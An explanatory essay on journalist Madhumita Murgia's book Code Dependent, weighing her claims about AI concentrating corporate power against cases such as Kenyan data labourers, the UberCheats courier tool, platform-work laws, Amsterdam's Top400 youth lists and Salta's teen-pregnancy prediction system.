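# Madhumita Murgia on public agency and checks on the power of AI companies

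## Why does Murgia think AI gives a few companies too much power?

Madhumita Murgia is an Indian-British journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI) for the *Financial Times* (FT). Her book *Code Dependent* (2024) tells the stories of people whose lives AI systems have changed, and argues that AI concentrates power in a few technology companies and takes control away from the people it affects. Murgia wants those people to have a say in how companies and governments build and use AI, and she wants a named person to be accountable for its decisions.

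Murgia worked on an HIV vaccine at Oxford, where she took degrees in biology and clinical immunology, according to her SXSW London speaker biography, *Madhumita Murgia*. She became a journalist in 2012 and worked at *Wired UK* and the *Telegraph* before joining the FT in 2016, as Tobitt reported in *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech* (2023). The FT made her its first AI editor at the start of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2026 it promoted her to tech and AI news editor, and she will oversee its global coverage of both, according to Roush's *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor* (2026).

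Murgia was for years an "inveterate techno-optimist", a phrase of hers quoted in *A Manifesto for AI Users*, Open Magazine's review of the book. By June 2024 she was calling herself a realist. Part of the change goes back to a story she reported in 2014 about cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people around the web. She recalled in Publishers Weekly's *I, Robot* (2024) that her reporting led her to data brokers, firms that trade in profiles of people who mostly don't know the firms exist. Her own profile covered her purchases, travel, behaviour and personality, and it was surprisingly accurate.

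*Code Dependent* is a book of reported cases from nine countries. In *How to Maintain Moral Authority Over AI Technology*, her summary of the book, Murgia explains that she had spent much of her career covering companies such as Google and Meta and wanted to write about everyone else, including gig workers, doctors, parents and refugees. She began with no fixed idea of whose stories to tell, but found as she reported that many belonged to people on the margins, among them migrants, women and people living in poverty. Some of the stories are hopeful. Ashita Singh, a doctor in rural India, tests software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays at a clinic that serves about a million people, and Murgia clearly admires the work.

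### What people stand to lose

Murgia's idea of lost agency comes from Albert Bandura, a Stanford psychologist who in the 1980s described agency, a person's ability to influence their own actions and circumstances, as part of human nature. Murgia's *Book of the Week* (2025), an extract from her 2024 book reprinted in the *Idler* magazine, sets out the three ways he thought people exercise it: individually; through proxies, who are people with expertise or authority such as doctors, police officers and elected representatives; and collectively, by pooling their knowledge and power.

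Murgia argues that AI erodes individual agency because people rarely know that an automated system is affecting them. When they do find out, the company usually claims that the system's workings are its intellectual property. AI also weakens proxy agency, because the official or doctor who ought to take up someone's case may trust the system blindly or understand it no better than the person asking for help. But in her account, the same opacity and inflexibility that defeat individuals have pushed people to organise, and she counts this growth in collective agency as an unexpected gain.

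Murgia describes agency as a *feeling* of control, and much of her evidence is about how people feel. This is a mistake, because an argument about power has to rest on what people can actually do. A woman who never learns that an algorithm scored her loan application feels no loss, but she has still lost something. The collective gain is also less certain than it looks, because people may band together when they have lost power and still not regain it.

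Murgia's argument depends largely on the idea of a "black box", a system that produces outputs in ways that the people it affects, and often its makers, cannot follow. Machine-learning models find statistical patterns in data, including patterns no human would spot, which makes them both useful and hard to explain. Murgia's example is software for diagnosing Covid-19. The researchers needed chest X-rays of pneumonia patients for comparison, but the collection they used happened to come from children aged one to five, so their models learned to tell children from adults.

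From this Murgia concludes that such systems have "unknowable cognitive patterns". That goes too far even for her own example, since somebody did work out what the models had learned. She was more careful in a June 2024 podcast interview, Hendrix's *Finding the Humanity in an Automated World* (2024), where she called the black box "partly true". Engineers know what data goes in and can adjust how the system weighs it, but they cannot write down an equation that leads from a given input to a given output. Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle, which a company chooses and a court or legislature can end. For someone who loses a benefit because of a computer's score, that secrecy will usually prevent an explanation long before the technical limits matter.

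### How the power builds up

Murgia made her case about company power in her book and in interviews around its publication in 2024. The parts of her argument connect, starting with data, though she doesn't present them as a single chain.

The term "data colonialism" comes from the academics Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. As Murgia explained it in Esquire Singapore's *How To Take Back Your Life From AI* (2024), colonial powers extracted cotton or oil, and technology companies now extract data. Silicon Valley firms use people in India, Argentina, Kenya and Bulgaria as data points, or as data labourers who tag images and text so that AI systems can learn from them. The firms build systems worth a fortune, but these people never see the full benefit. She extends the idea to richer countries, where companies have trained their models on the work of writers, musicians and artists, largely without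 paying for it.

The analogy works well for showing who profits, but less well for showing what other people lose. A photograph stays with its owner after a company copies it, unlike oil, which is gone once pumped. The comparison also leaves little room for the violence of actual colonial rule. The complaint about shares and consent still holds, because companies take something of value on terms that the people who produced it had no part in setting. Data also accumulates, which matters for the argument about power because a company with billions of users collects more every day, while a newcomer starts with none.

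Murgia also named research, finance and data as the barriers that keep AI in the hands of a few, according to ThePrint's *'Neither artificial, nor intelligent'*, an undated report of a talk she gave in New Delhi. She told Esquire Singapore that she expected an "explosion of innovation" among businesses that build products on top of existing models. But she could not see how anyone would compete in making the underlying models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, without the money, computing infrastructure and data that three or four companies had.

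The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against corporate concentration, explains the mechanism more fully in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. Around 2012 it became clear that existing algorithms improved substantially when researchers gave them more data and computing power. The big technology companies already had both, and they hired the specialists. The whole field came to work on the principle that "bigger is better", which suited the firms that could afford to be biggest. The institute also points out that Microsoft backs OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google back Anthropic. A start-up can make a better model than the big companies and still pay them a large part of its money to rent computers.

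Governments also depend on a few technology companies. Murgia told Esquire Singapore that government infrastructure now runs on cloud services, meaning computing rented from someone else's data centres, and that there are four or five major providers. States have always bought from private firms, but she worries that they no longer have the expertise or equipment to do without these providers. She borrows a comparison from Cori Crider, a lawyer who once represented prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and now fights algorithms. Crider had been reading about the East India Company and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which played a part in the coup in Iran (in 1953, though Murgia put it in the 1970s), and about how companies become "state-like" while the state comes to rely on them.

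Crider's comparison with the East India Company holds for a government's dependence on a company, but not for the company's own powers. The East India Company had an army and collected taxes. No cloud provider does either, and a government can still fine one, tax it or break it up. The dependence matters because an elected government is the most important proxy, in Bandura's sense, that most people have. If ministers would struggle to run the tax system without a certain company, they will think harder before they cross it, which makes the government a weaker proxy when citizens need it to act against that company.

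Murgia is also concerned about the values of the people who build AI. ThePrint reports that in New Delhi she repeatedly mentioned a small, homogeneous group in Silicon Valley whose decisions affect everyone who uses AI. AI's makers choose the data and decide what the product is for, and Murgia thinks they also shape what the rest of us can imagine. She told Esquire Singapore that most public visions of AI come from the companies selling it, and that she would like to hear what teachers, public servants and prosecutors would want from it. One technologist looked forward to AI that makes up bedtime stories for children, a future Murgia hopes not to be around for.

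Murgia says none of this requires anyone to behave badly. Her book ends at a Vatican meeting where Jewish, Catholic and Muslim leaders discussed moral limits for AI with technology companies and governments. Some reviewers found this an odd ending. She told Hendrix she chose it because a rabbi there had said to her that religious leaders had made huge mistakes over the years, and that much of the blame lay with power. She saw the same danger in technology companies whose staff may well mean to do good. The lesson is useful because, if the trouble lies in the position a company holds, the usual reply about its good intentions, ethics board or charming chief executive is irrelevant.

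### The argument in 2026

Those statements are now more than two years old, but Murgia still covers the companies. In Financial Times' *AI Labs* (2026), a podcast episode from May, she discusses whether Google can catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic thanks to its cash, its talent and its own AI chips. Although this is a reporter's question about who is winning, it suggests that the assets she listed in 2024 still decide who can compete.

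Some of what she described has become more visible. The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026), a newspaper column from July, notes that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended the latest G7 summit, where national leaders treated them as peers. Crider's word "state-like" seems less exaggerated after that, although attending a summit is only a sign of influence and doesn't show how much the companies have.

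AI executives have also begun to voice the complaint that a handful of firms hold too much power. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Angelo reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the 'overnight' and accidental* (2026). In June Microsoft's Satya Nadella warned against an economy in which a few models dominate, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) reported a similar warning from OpenAI's chief executive in August. It would be premature for critics to claim vindication. Microsoft rents computers to people who run many different models, so it has little to lose by warning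 about overly powerful model makers, and a company that calls its own product world-changing is also advertising it.

Competition regulators were supposed to settle part of this question, and in June 2024 Murgia described two of their inquiries as open. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was examining whether cloud computing companies had an unfair hold over companies that build AI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was looking at Microsoft's links with OpenAI and Mistral, a French start-up.

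In January 2025, the FTC's staff warned in a report that such partnerships could restrict rivals' access to computing power and skilled people, make it expensive for an AI developer to change cloud provider, and give the cloud company sensitive information about a business it competes with. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The CMA had already decided in May 2024 that the Mistral deal did not qualify for a merger investigation, and in March 2025 it reached the same view on OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over the company but had not taken control of it. A separate CMA inquiry into cloud computing ended in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and it recommended that the authority consider using newer powers against both. Officials in two countries had therefore found roughly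 the same problems as Murgia but left the partnerships in place. Merger law deals with control, so it can fail to cover a company that depends on another without being controlled by it.

The best evidence against Murgia's view comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best of them were only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If followers can catch up that closely, the barrier to making models is lower than Murgia thought in 2024, at least for well-funded followers. Open-weight models also have practical advantages. A hospital that runs one on its own machines can keep patients' records in the building. Nobody can raise the price of the model or withdraw it, and the hospital's own engineers can retrain it if they dislike the values its makers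 put in.

Open-weight models reduce dependence on the companies that make models, but do much less to reduce dependence on cloud providers and chipmakers. A city council that downloads a free model will probably run it on rented computers, so it replaces dependence on OpenAI with dependence on Amazon or Microsoft, which it may have depended on already. According to rough industry estimates for 2026 in the Miami Herald, one company accounts for about 75 per cent of the specialised hardware for training AI at scale, and one foundry for about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. These figures also complicate Murgia's picture, because the cloud giants are themselves customers of firms they don't control, which would help explain Google's decision to design its own chips.

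Open models don't help the people affected by decisions made with AI. A courier whose pay is calculated by an app is no better off if the app runs on an open model, because the app's owner still decides what the model does, without explaining why.

Concentrated power can also be fragile. In 2025 the AI Now Institute called the industry a bubble, pointed to billions in losses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and described the big firms' power as both real and "vastly inflated". But a crash might not help the citizens Murgia is concerned about. A state is worse off when a supplier it relies on is failing, and the institute expects the cloud owners to benefit from the data-centre boom even if AI disappoints.

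### What the cases can carry

Marie Oldfield doubted that the book's evidence supports its claims about power. In *Code dependent*, a review for the London School of Economics, Oldfield (2024) found the case studies compelling but nearly everything around them weak. She complained that Murgia gives no method, doesn't explain why she chose these people over others, and backs strong views with "cherry-picked" research, some of it found by browsing the papers of a few media-friendly experts. According to Oldfield, Murgia never defines "algorithm", gives a technically wrong account of machine-learning models, and misunderstands what a "clean data set" is. Oldfield also objected that Murgia doesn't ask how being fired by software differs from being fired by a manager, and that she accepts the use of patients' X-rays without discussing consent, yet treats facial recognition as an invasion of privacy.

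Some of Oldfield's criticisms are weak. She takes the descriptions of large workforces sorting images by hand as proof that Murgia doesn't know how developers design algorithms, but many people do label data, and many systems learn from those labels. She is right that poor data does not *necessarily* cause bias, but that doesn't refute much. Her points about comparison with human managers and about selection are good. Asking a reporter for a sampling frame would usually be unfair, but it is fair here because Murgia aimed for more than reportage. In *Exploring The Human Stories Behind AI*, a July 2024 interview (Patel and Murgia), she said a book of this length needed a "much deeper thesis of change" than news does.

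A reported case can prove that something happens and show how, including the order of events, which no survey would capture. One good case is enough to disprove a claim that a system never harms anybody. But it doesn't show how often the harm occurs or whether people fared better under the clerk whom the computer replaced. Murgia says she looked for nuanced encounters with AI and didn't decide in advance whose they would be. Even so, the dozen or so people she found are not a representative sample, so the pattern she noticed, that harm falls mostly on marginal groups, is a hypothesis for researchers to test with quantitative data.

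Murgia's cases also don't fully support her thesis about companies. The people in the book are mostly harmed by the organisations that use a system, such as a delivery app, a police force or a city, and only some of those systems involve big technology companies. In Salta, Argentina, the city government worked with Microsoft on a system to predict teenage pregnancies. But according to ThePrint, academics and the Dutch police built ProKid, the software meant to predict which children in Amsterdam were at risk of criminal behaviour. Families there had no say even without a trillion-dollar company involved, and breaking up Microsoft would not have helped them. Murgia's evidence that people lack control over the systems used to judge them is therefore stronger than her evidence that a few companies are the cause.

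## How could workers and citizens gain a say over AI?

Murgia opens *Code Dependent* in Nairobi, among data labourers. Self-driving car software learns to recognise pedestrians from thousands of pictures in which these workers have marked them. Murgia told Hendrix that hundreds of thousands of people do such work for outsourcing firms such as Sama in Kenya and others in India and the Philippines.

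Her pay figures vary between interviews. She told Helena Vieira of *LSE Business Review* that workers earn about $3 an hour in Nairobi and $4 in Sofia, where refugees do similar work from home. She gave Esquire Singapore a figure of $2.50, and in Iyer's *Time To Hold Big-Tech Accountable For Using Cheap Labour* (2024) she put the industry's rate at the equivalent of $4. The figures differ partly because she was talking about different countries and partly because she was speaking loosely ("$4 an hour, whatever that is", she said to Hendrix). Any of these sums is tiny for the clients, which include some of the richest companies in the world.

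Murgia readily admits that it is also a decent wage in Nairobi. Most of the workers she met there came from Kibera, a large slum, and had sold food on the street or done domestic or construction work. The new job gave them sick pay, and some could now pay school fees or their parents' medical bills. She told Iyer that nobody was mistreating them. In Sofia she met Hiba, an Iraqi mother of three who earned 60 cents an image and at least four euros an hour, according to The Week's *'Code Dependent': Madhumita Murgia reveals how AI is targeting the marginalised*. Hiba trained her family to label images too. Together they made $600 to $1,200 a month but had expenses of about $1,600, so they also helped run a beauty salon to cover the gap.

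These workers lack a voice. In Nairobi they have hourly targets and limited breaks, they often don't know who the client is, and they aren't allowed to raise concerns. Many sign non-disclosure agreements that stop them telling their families, or even a lawyer, whom they work for. Evening work suited Hiba, but a new shift system stopped her doing it. She thought this was unfair and complained directly to the client, and the platform suspended her for a month, a problem that doubling her pay would not have solved.

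Murgia asks for fair pay, labour rights and a share in the gains from AI, though she leaves the form of that share open. She asks Iyer why someone in India should earn less than someone in New Orleans for the same job. But if workers in Nairobi cost as much as workers in New Orleans, most clients would have no reason to hire in Nairobi, and the workers there could be back selling food on the street. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, argued that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions human trafficking Kenya*. That view is convenient for an employer, and although it may justify paying less than American wages in Kibera, it hardly justifies paying $2.50 instead of $4.

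Joshua Huminski, reviewing Murgia's book for Diplomatic Courier, thought that one could remove AI from nearly every story and still see the main problems. Murgia told Esquire Singapore that data labelling follows "a standard outsourcing model". They are largely right, which is good news for the workers, because countries have a century of experience with unions, minimum wages and factory inspectors. Data work still differs from other outsourced work in two ways. A garment worker can read the label she sews into a shirt, but a data labourer may not know who the client is, and then has nobody to bargain with or embarrass. Software also now does much of the supervising. A Kenyan content moderator told AlgorithmWatch, in *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*, that bonuses, schedules and contract renewals depended closely on scores the system generated.

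### How couriers checked the app

Gig workers deal with such software all day. A delivery app selects which courier to offer a job and sets the pay by "dynamic pricing", so it changes with demand and may rise when it rains. The company keeps the data and the formula. Murgia told Vieira that couriers everywhere valued being able to choose their hours but couldn't work out how to earn more or check whether their pay was correct.

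In 2020, Armin Samii, an unemployed computer scientist delivering for Uber Eats by bicycle in Pittsburgh, earned $16 for a delivery that took an hour and a half. He checked the distance and, as he told Salon in *Programmers say Uber Eats is systematically underpaying their workers* (2020), found that Uber had paid him for one mile when he had travelled four. The company denied by email that there was a bug. He eventually got someone on the phone, with permission to record the call, and Uber admitted the error and paid him another $4.

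Samii then spent 16 hours writing a free tool, UberCheats, as Murgia related in *The delivery rider who took on his faceless boss* (2024). Uber generally hid exact delivery addresses after a trip, but the receipts contained GPS coordinates. The tool read the start and end points, calculated the shortest route between them, and compared it with the distance Uber had paid for, according to Hirsh in *Data is never neutral*. He counted a trip as underpaid if Uber's figure was at least half a mile too low.

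On Samii's own delivery the gap was three miles, well over the threshold, and Uber's $4 correction came to about $1.33 per missing mile. Customer Contact Week Digital reported in *Programmer makes claims of systematic flaw in Uber Eats pay structure* that, in an early batch of data from around 160 couriers, 21 per cent of trips fell short, by an average of 1.3 miles. At that rate a courier would lose about $1.73 on each of those trips, though the figure is only illustrative because pay varies.

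An underpayment of $1.73 is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Most people wouldn't notice it, and anyone who complained would probably get the same emails that Samii got. But couriers eventually logged about 6,000 trips, and 17 per cent of them, or roughly 1,000, appeared to be underpaid. It is harder for a company to dismiss a thousand bad receipts as a glitch than to dismiss one. Sharing evidence in this way turns a private grievance into what Bandura called collective agency. It also helps with Oldfield's question about how a software boss differs from a human one, because an error in a formula can affect thousands of people at once, and they can find it by comparing receipts.

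The 17 per cent figure doesn't apply to Uber Eats as a whole, because couriers who suspected that Uber had cheated them had the most reason to install the tool. The share of underpaid trips also fell as more data came in, from Samii's first estimate of 25 to 30 per cent. Murgia told Vieira that nobody ever established whether Uber had underpaid people by mistake or on purpose. Uber told Salon that couriers now saw a price before accepting a job, and that it worked to make prices reflect distance, effort and time.

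UberCheats was also fragile. Only a few hundred workers had installed it when Google took it down over a trademark complaint from Uber, though Google restored it after Samii appealed. The tool depended on Samii, a courier who happened to have a master's degree in computer science from Berkeley, according to his biography in Data & Society's *Living in the Shadow of AI and Data*.

Others have since done the same with more help. Workers for Shipt, an American delivery app, pooled their pay data and found that a new algorithm had cut pay substantially for 40 per cent of them, according to Slashdot's *Shipt's Pay Algorithm Squeezed Gig Workers. They Fought Back*. In Britain, Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 drivers for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' pay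 fell, Uber's cut rose, and drivers spent longer waiting for jobs. These changes came after the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers", entitled to holiday pay and the minimum wage. Murgia had told Iyer that such rulings would push Uber to behave more ethically around the world. They do guarantee drivers a minimum, but Uber still decides how to calculate any pay above it.

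### Laws for platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers both employment status and the automated systems that set pay. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so any effect on pay is still to come. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems they use and the main factors behind those systems' decisions, including decisions about pay. They must also give workers a way to contact one another without the platform monitoring them. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help the workers' representatives assess changes to these systems.

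The paid expert may prove the most useful part, because couriers would no longer have to wait for someone like Samii to come along. But the directive sets no wage, and the "main factors" would not give couriers the full pay formula. A courier could learn that distance affects pay and still not know that the app had measured the distance wrongly. Hiba, who worked from an EU country, might have received a written reason for her suspension if her platform used automated systems of the kind the directive covers, but she would not have gained a right to talk to the client.

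The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, is preparing rules that could reach further. In June 2025 its members chose to draft a binding convention on platform work and a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final decision for the June 2026 conference. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification often takes years. The platform work convention would also fit freelancers on a platform better than employees of an outsourcing firm like Sama.

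Companies usually warn that such rules will destroy jobs. New York City tested this when it set a minimum pay rate for app couriers. Average pay rose from $5.05 to $21.04 an hour, while deliveries grew by 24 per cent to 3.3 million a week, according to the *Delivery Worker Tipping Report* by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Deliveries might have grown faster without the rule, and Uber Eats and DoorDash recovered some goodwill with customers at the couriers' expense by making it harder to tip. Tips fell by more than $550 million. Still, the predicted collapse didn't come, partly because the companies couldn't move local delivery work abroad.

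### Kenya, where the work can leave

Companies can easily move data work out of a country, as has happened in Kenya. The country's best-known dispute over this work involves content moderators, who decide which posts Facebook should remove and so watch killings and child abuse for hours a day. Sama employed them in Nairobi on Meta's behalf. One of them, Daniel Motaung, sued both companies in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union busting and poor mental health support. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi operation, and more than 180 moderators sued over their dismissal. They claim they earned about $2.20 an hour, while moderators elsewhere earned $18 to $20, as Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (2026). The companies deny the allegations.

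Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not registered in Kenya and did not employ the moderators, but it lost repeatedly. One judge ruled that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Mediation failed in 2023, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases proceed. In April 2026 the labour court, which has combined the cases, ordered a Meta director to face cross-examination, as Capital Business reported in *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Four years after Motaung sued, the moderators were still waiting for a hearing date.

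These rulings matter beyond Facebook. If the client counts as an employer, it can no longer avoid an employer's responsibilities by using a contractor, the arrangement that leaves data labourers with nobody to bargain with. Workers have also organised. Computer Weekly reported that 150 of them founded the African Content Moderators Union, and Kenya's Data Labelers Association has 1,100 members, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta*.

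Two months after the appeal ruling, Kenya's government proposed a Business Laws (Amendment) Bill that would make outsourcing firms alone answerable for workers' claims. In *Kenya*, SOMO, a research group critical of corporate power, reports that President William Ruto told a public meeting Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. He promised that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Meta denies lobbying for the Bill. Digital workers and campaigners asked the High Court to stop the Bill, arguing that the Senate had passed it without proper public participation. In June 2026 a judge dismissed their petition as premature because Parliament was still considering the Bill, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Star's *Court declines to halt controversial Business Laws Bill* (2026).

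Ruto's fear was reasonable. Kenya has about 35,000 outsourcing jobs and hopes for 100,000, according to *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025) in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. Some of Meta's moderation work is already done in Ghana. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing its Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Equidem, a labour rights group, argued in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* that Meta was avoiding accountability. Some of the dismissed workers had been labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses, and details of the project had leaked. The timing is consistent with Equidem's argument but doesn't prove it. In August, 30 former workers sued Meta and Sama, asking the court to declare their non-disclosure agreements void.

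So the objection that higher labour costs drive work away holds for a country that acts alone. It is much weaker against rules that bind the client wherever the work goes, because Meta would then gain nothing by moving work from Nairobi to Accra. Those rules would have to come from the clients' home countries or from many poorer countries acting together, and neither looks likely soon. Until then, wages can fall well below Sama's. The Decoder reported in *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* that Chinese AI companies recruit Kenyan students over WhatsApp, without contracts, and pay as little as $5.42 for shifts of up to 12 hours.

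The risk of automation is a harder objection to answer. Murgia told Iyer that many labellers are automating their own jobs, and higher wages would give clients another reason to hurry. But these clients are in the business of automation, and they will probably stop paying people to label images as soon as a model does it well enough, whether the wage is $2.50 or $5 an hour. Holding wages down would do little to delay that. Advance notice, severance pay and training for other work would help labellers more, because ordinary employers give no weight to their experience, as one Kenyan labeller told WageIndicator.

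### Citizens

A third Kenyan case shows how much people outside the industry can depend on workers inside it. Facebook posts called Abrham Meareg's father, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, a "snake" during the Tigray war, and in November 2021 a group of men shot him dead outside his home. Meareg, another Ethiopian and a Kenyan institute are suing Meta, alleging that its algorithms amplified hatred. The High Court accepted the case because Facebook moderated content in Nairobi when they filed it, according to Gathimba in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026). Without the moderators there, the plaintiffs might have had no court to go to. The judges were due to hear arguments about new evidence on 12 November 2026.

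Murgia would like citizens to have a say long before anyone needs to go to court. She told Hendrix that sociologists and philosophers should help shape AI, along with teachers and doctors, whose jobs it will change. She explained to Iyer that engineers currently decide which errors a system may make. For example, someone building a fraud detector has to decide how many honest people may be investigated for each cheat it catches. A computer science degree doesn't particularly prepare someone for that decision, and the honest people affected may have their own views on it.

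Families in Amsterdam had no say over ProKid, the crime-prediction software for children, but the city was far more careful with Smart Check, a system meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported in a joint 2025 investigation that the city left out nationality and gender as inputs, chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and tested it for bias. The city also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and their advocates.

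The council was sharply critical, but the city still ran a pilot in 2023. An early version of the model had wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, so the developers adjusted the training data. In the pilot, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and Amsterdam abandoned it.

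The city dropped Smart Check because of the pilot's results, not the council's objections. The developers could act on advice about making the model fairer, but not on the view that the city shouldn't score poor people at all. Murgia wants "more people in the conversation", but the council was already included and its objections still didn't stop the project. A veto would go too far, since 15 advisers don't answer to voters and might block a system that treats applicants better than tired caseworkers do. A fair compromise would be to consult such a body before the city commits any money, and to require the responsible politician to answer each objection publicly. Welfare recipients need that kind of rule more than couriers do, because couriers can at least log off, and a delivery app can't operate without them.

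## Who should answer when an automated decision does harm?

Even a system that its subjects helped to design will sometimes make the wrong decision about a person. Murgia's test for what should happen then is who "holds the pen". She told Hendrix that when software helps decide who gets a benefit, extra hospital care or bail, somebody should oversee the outcome, and the person affected should be able to appeal and ask for a human alternative. In the summary of her book, she adds that it must be possible to identify who is ultimately accountable.

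Otherwise, she thinks, responsibility disappears. The software's maker only supplied a score, the institution that bought the software can't explain the score, and the official went along with it. Officials often do this because people tend to trust a computer's output more than the evidence warrants, a habit known as automation bias. When the software is wrong, Murgia says, often nobody is there to catch the mistake. She is fairly hopeful about the remedy. She told Vieira that we can fix human error, weak regulation and institutional bias, so we don't need to fix a technology few of us understand.

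### Amsterdam's lists

Murgia's main example is Diana, a single mother in Amsterdam whose two sons were on official lists of young people thought likely to commit serious crimes. Police software called ProKid supplied one batch of names, and officials found the others by counting arrests and other entries in people's files. But in Patel and Murgia she describes a list generated by an algorithm that used "forms of machine learning", and ThePrint mentions only ProKid.

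The city launched its Top600 list in 2011 for people already known for robbery, burglary or serious violence. The Top400 list followed a few years later, for people aged roughly 12 to 23 who had done less but worried the authorities. Fieke Jansen's report *Top400* (2022), written for PILP, a Dutch human rights litigation group, gives the best account of how names got onto the second list. It draws on more than 4,000 pages of official documents. On 1 July 2016 the city added 125 young people to the list using ProKid+, a model that estimated whether someone aged 12 to 18 would commit a robbery. The model used police records of incidents involving the child, incidents at the child's address, and the people the child had got into trouble with.

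Mayor Femke Halsema answered the criticism in a letter to the council, the City of Amsterdam's *Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak* (2022). She called ProKid+ a one-off trial. Each of the 125 also had to have been arrested as a suspect at least once, and staff checked every name by hand. The city then dropped the model because families found its weighting of risks hard to follow, and by November 2022 nobody's place on the list depended on it.

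The other names came from fixed criteria, which combined arrests with warning signs such as truancy, a court order or violence at home. Officials' judgement had shaped those criteria, because the city had asked its boroughs to name their ten worst troublemakers and analysts then looked for what those young people's files had in common. Halsema stressed that the city also used research on risk factors and that ethnicity and postcode never counted. But a boy in a heavily policed neighbourhood will have a thicker police file than one who behaves the same way elsewhere, so leaving out his postcode doesn't help him much.

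The Top400 is now called Safe Alternative. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Person-centred approach*, last updated in September 2025, selection only involves adding up events and checking who meets each criterion. A clerk could do this by hand. But the harms Murgia describes came from being on the list, regardless of how a name got there. One official told the city that police constantly asked a boy for his ID in the street. A law that covered only AI might have protected the 125 but not the others.

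Amsterdam also assigned each young person a "director", an official who drew up a plan and coordinated the agencies involved. But an internal briefing told staff who spoke to parents of the ProKid+ group not to name the system or mention the likelihood of offending, and parents can't dispute a score they don't know about. In December 2016 the coordinating office advised the mayor to pause the use of ProKid+, but kept the 125 young people on the list for the full two years. A named official is little use to a family unless the family can check the reasons for a selection and someone has the power to remove a name from the list. The city says directors can now ask for a selection to be reassessed, and since 2018 someone has delivered the letter in person and explained it.

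The city's defence has some force. In 2022, 88 per cent of new entrants already had a court-imposed measure, so most were not children who had only stolen a can of cola. It is less clear whether the lists prevent crime. *Amsterdam Top 600 youth crime prevention project flops* (DutchNews, 2023) reports justice ministry research that found slightly higher reoffending among people on the older list, the Top600, than in a comparison group. Top600 members had more serious records, so this result can't show whether the Top400 worked.

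### Salta's 86 per cent

Finding anyone to hold responsible was much harder in Salta, in northern Argentina. The pregnancy-prediction system there belonged to the province's Ministry of Early Childhood, though Murgia attributes it to the city government. The ministry worked with Microsoft and the Conin Foundation, a charity whose president campaigned against abortion and condoms. Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda (2023) reconstructed the design in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos*. Surveyors collected data on people in poor districts in 2016 and 2017, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. The head of the household gave consent for minors. The data went into a boosted decision tree, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the one before. The ministry received a list of girls' names, each with a probability of pregnancy.

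Nobody explained what the ministry would do with the list. When an interviewer asked whether the programme included sex education and contraceptives, the official in charge said only that his team gave the results to the relevant departments. This is a clear example of the problem Murgia describes. WIRED's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022) points out that refusing to take part was also difficult, because families relied on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk.

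Murgia reports that the system was 86 per cent accurate. The figure seems to come from the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, who said on television in 2018 that the technology could identify a girl who was "86% predestined to have a teenage pregnancy". A probability for one girl doesn't measure how often the system was right. Others involved claimed accuracy of almost 90 per cent, or 98.2 per cent, but the government never published official figures.

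Even a true figure of 86 per cent would have meant less than it seems. Suppose that 100 girls out of 1,000 will become pregnant, a number chosen only for illustration. A program that always answers "no" is 90 per cent accurate, but it is useless because it identifies none of those 100 girls. A model that is right about 86 per cent of the girls who will become pregnant and 86 per cent of those who won't correctly flags 86 girls, but it also flags 126 of the other 900. About six in ten of the 212 girls on the ministry's list shouldn't be there. That share rises as the outcome gets rarer, so an official should ask what share of the flagged people the system gets right.

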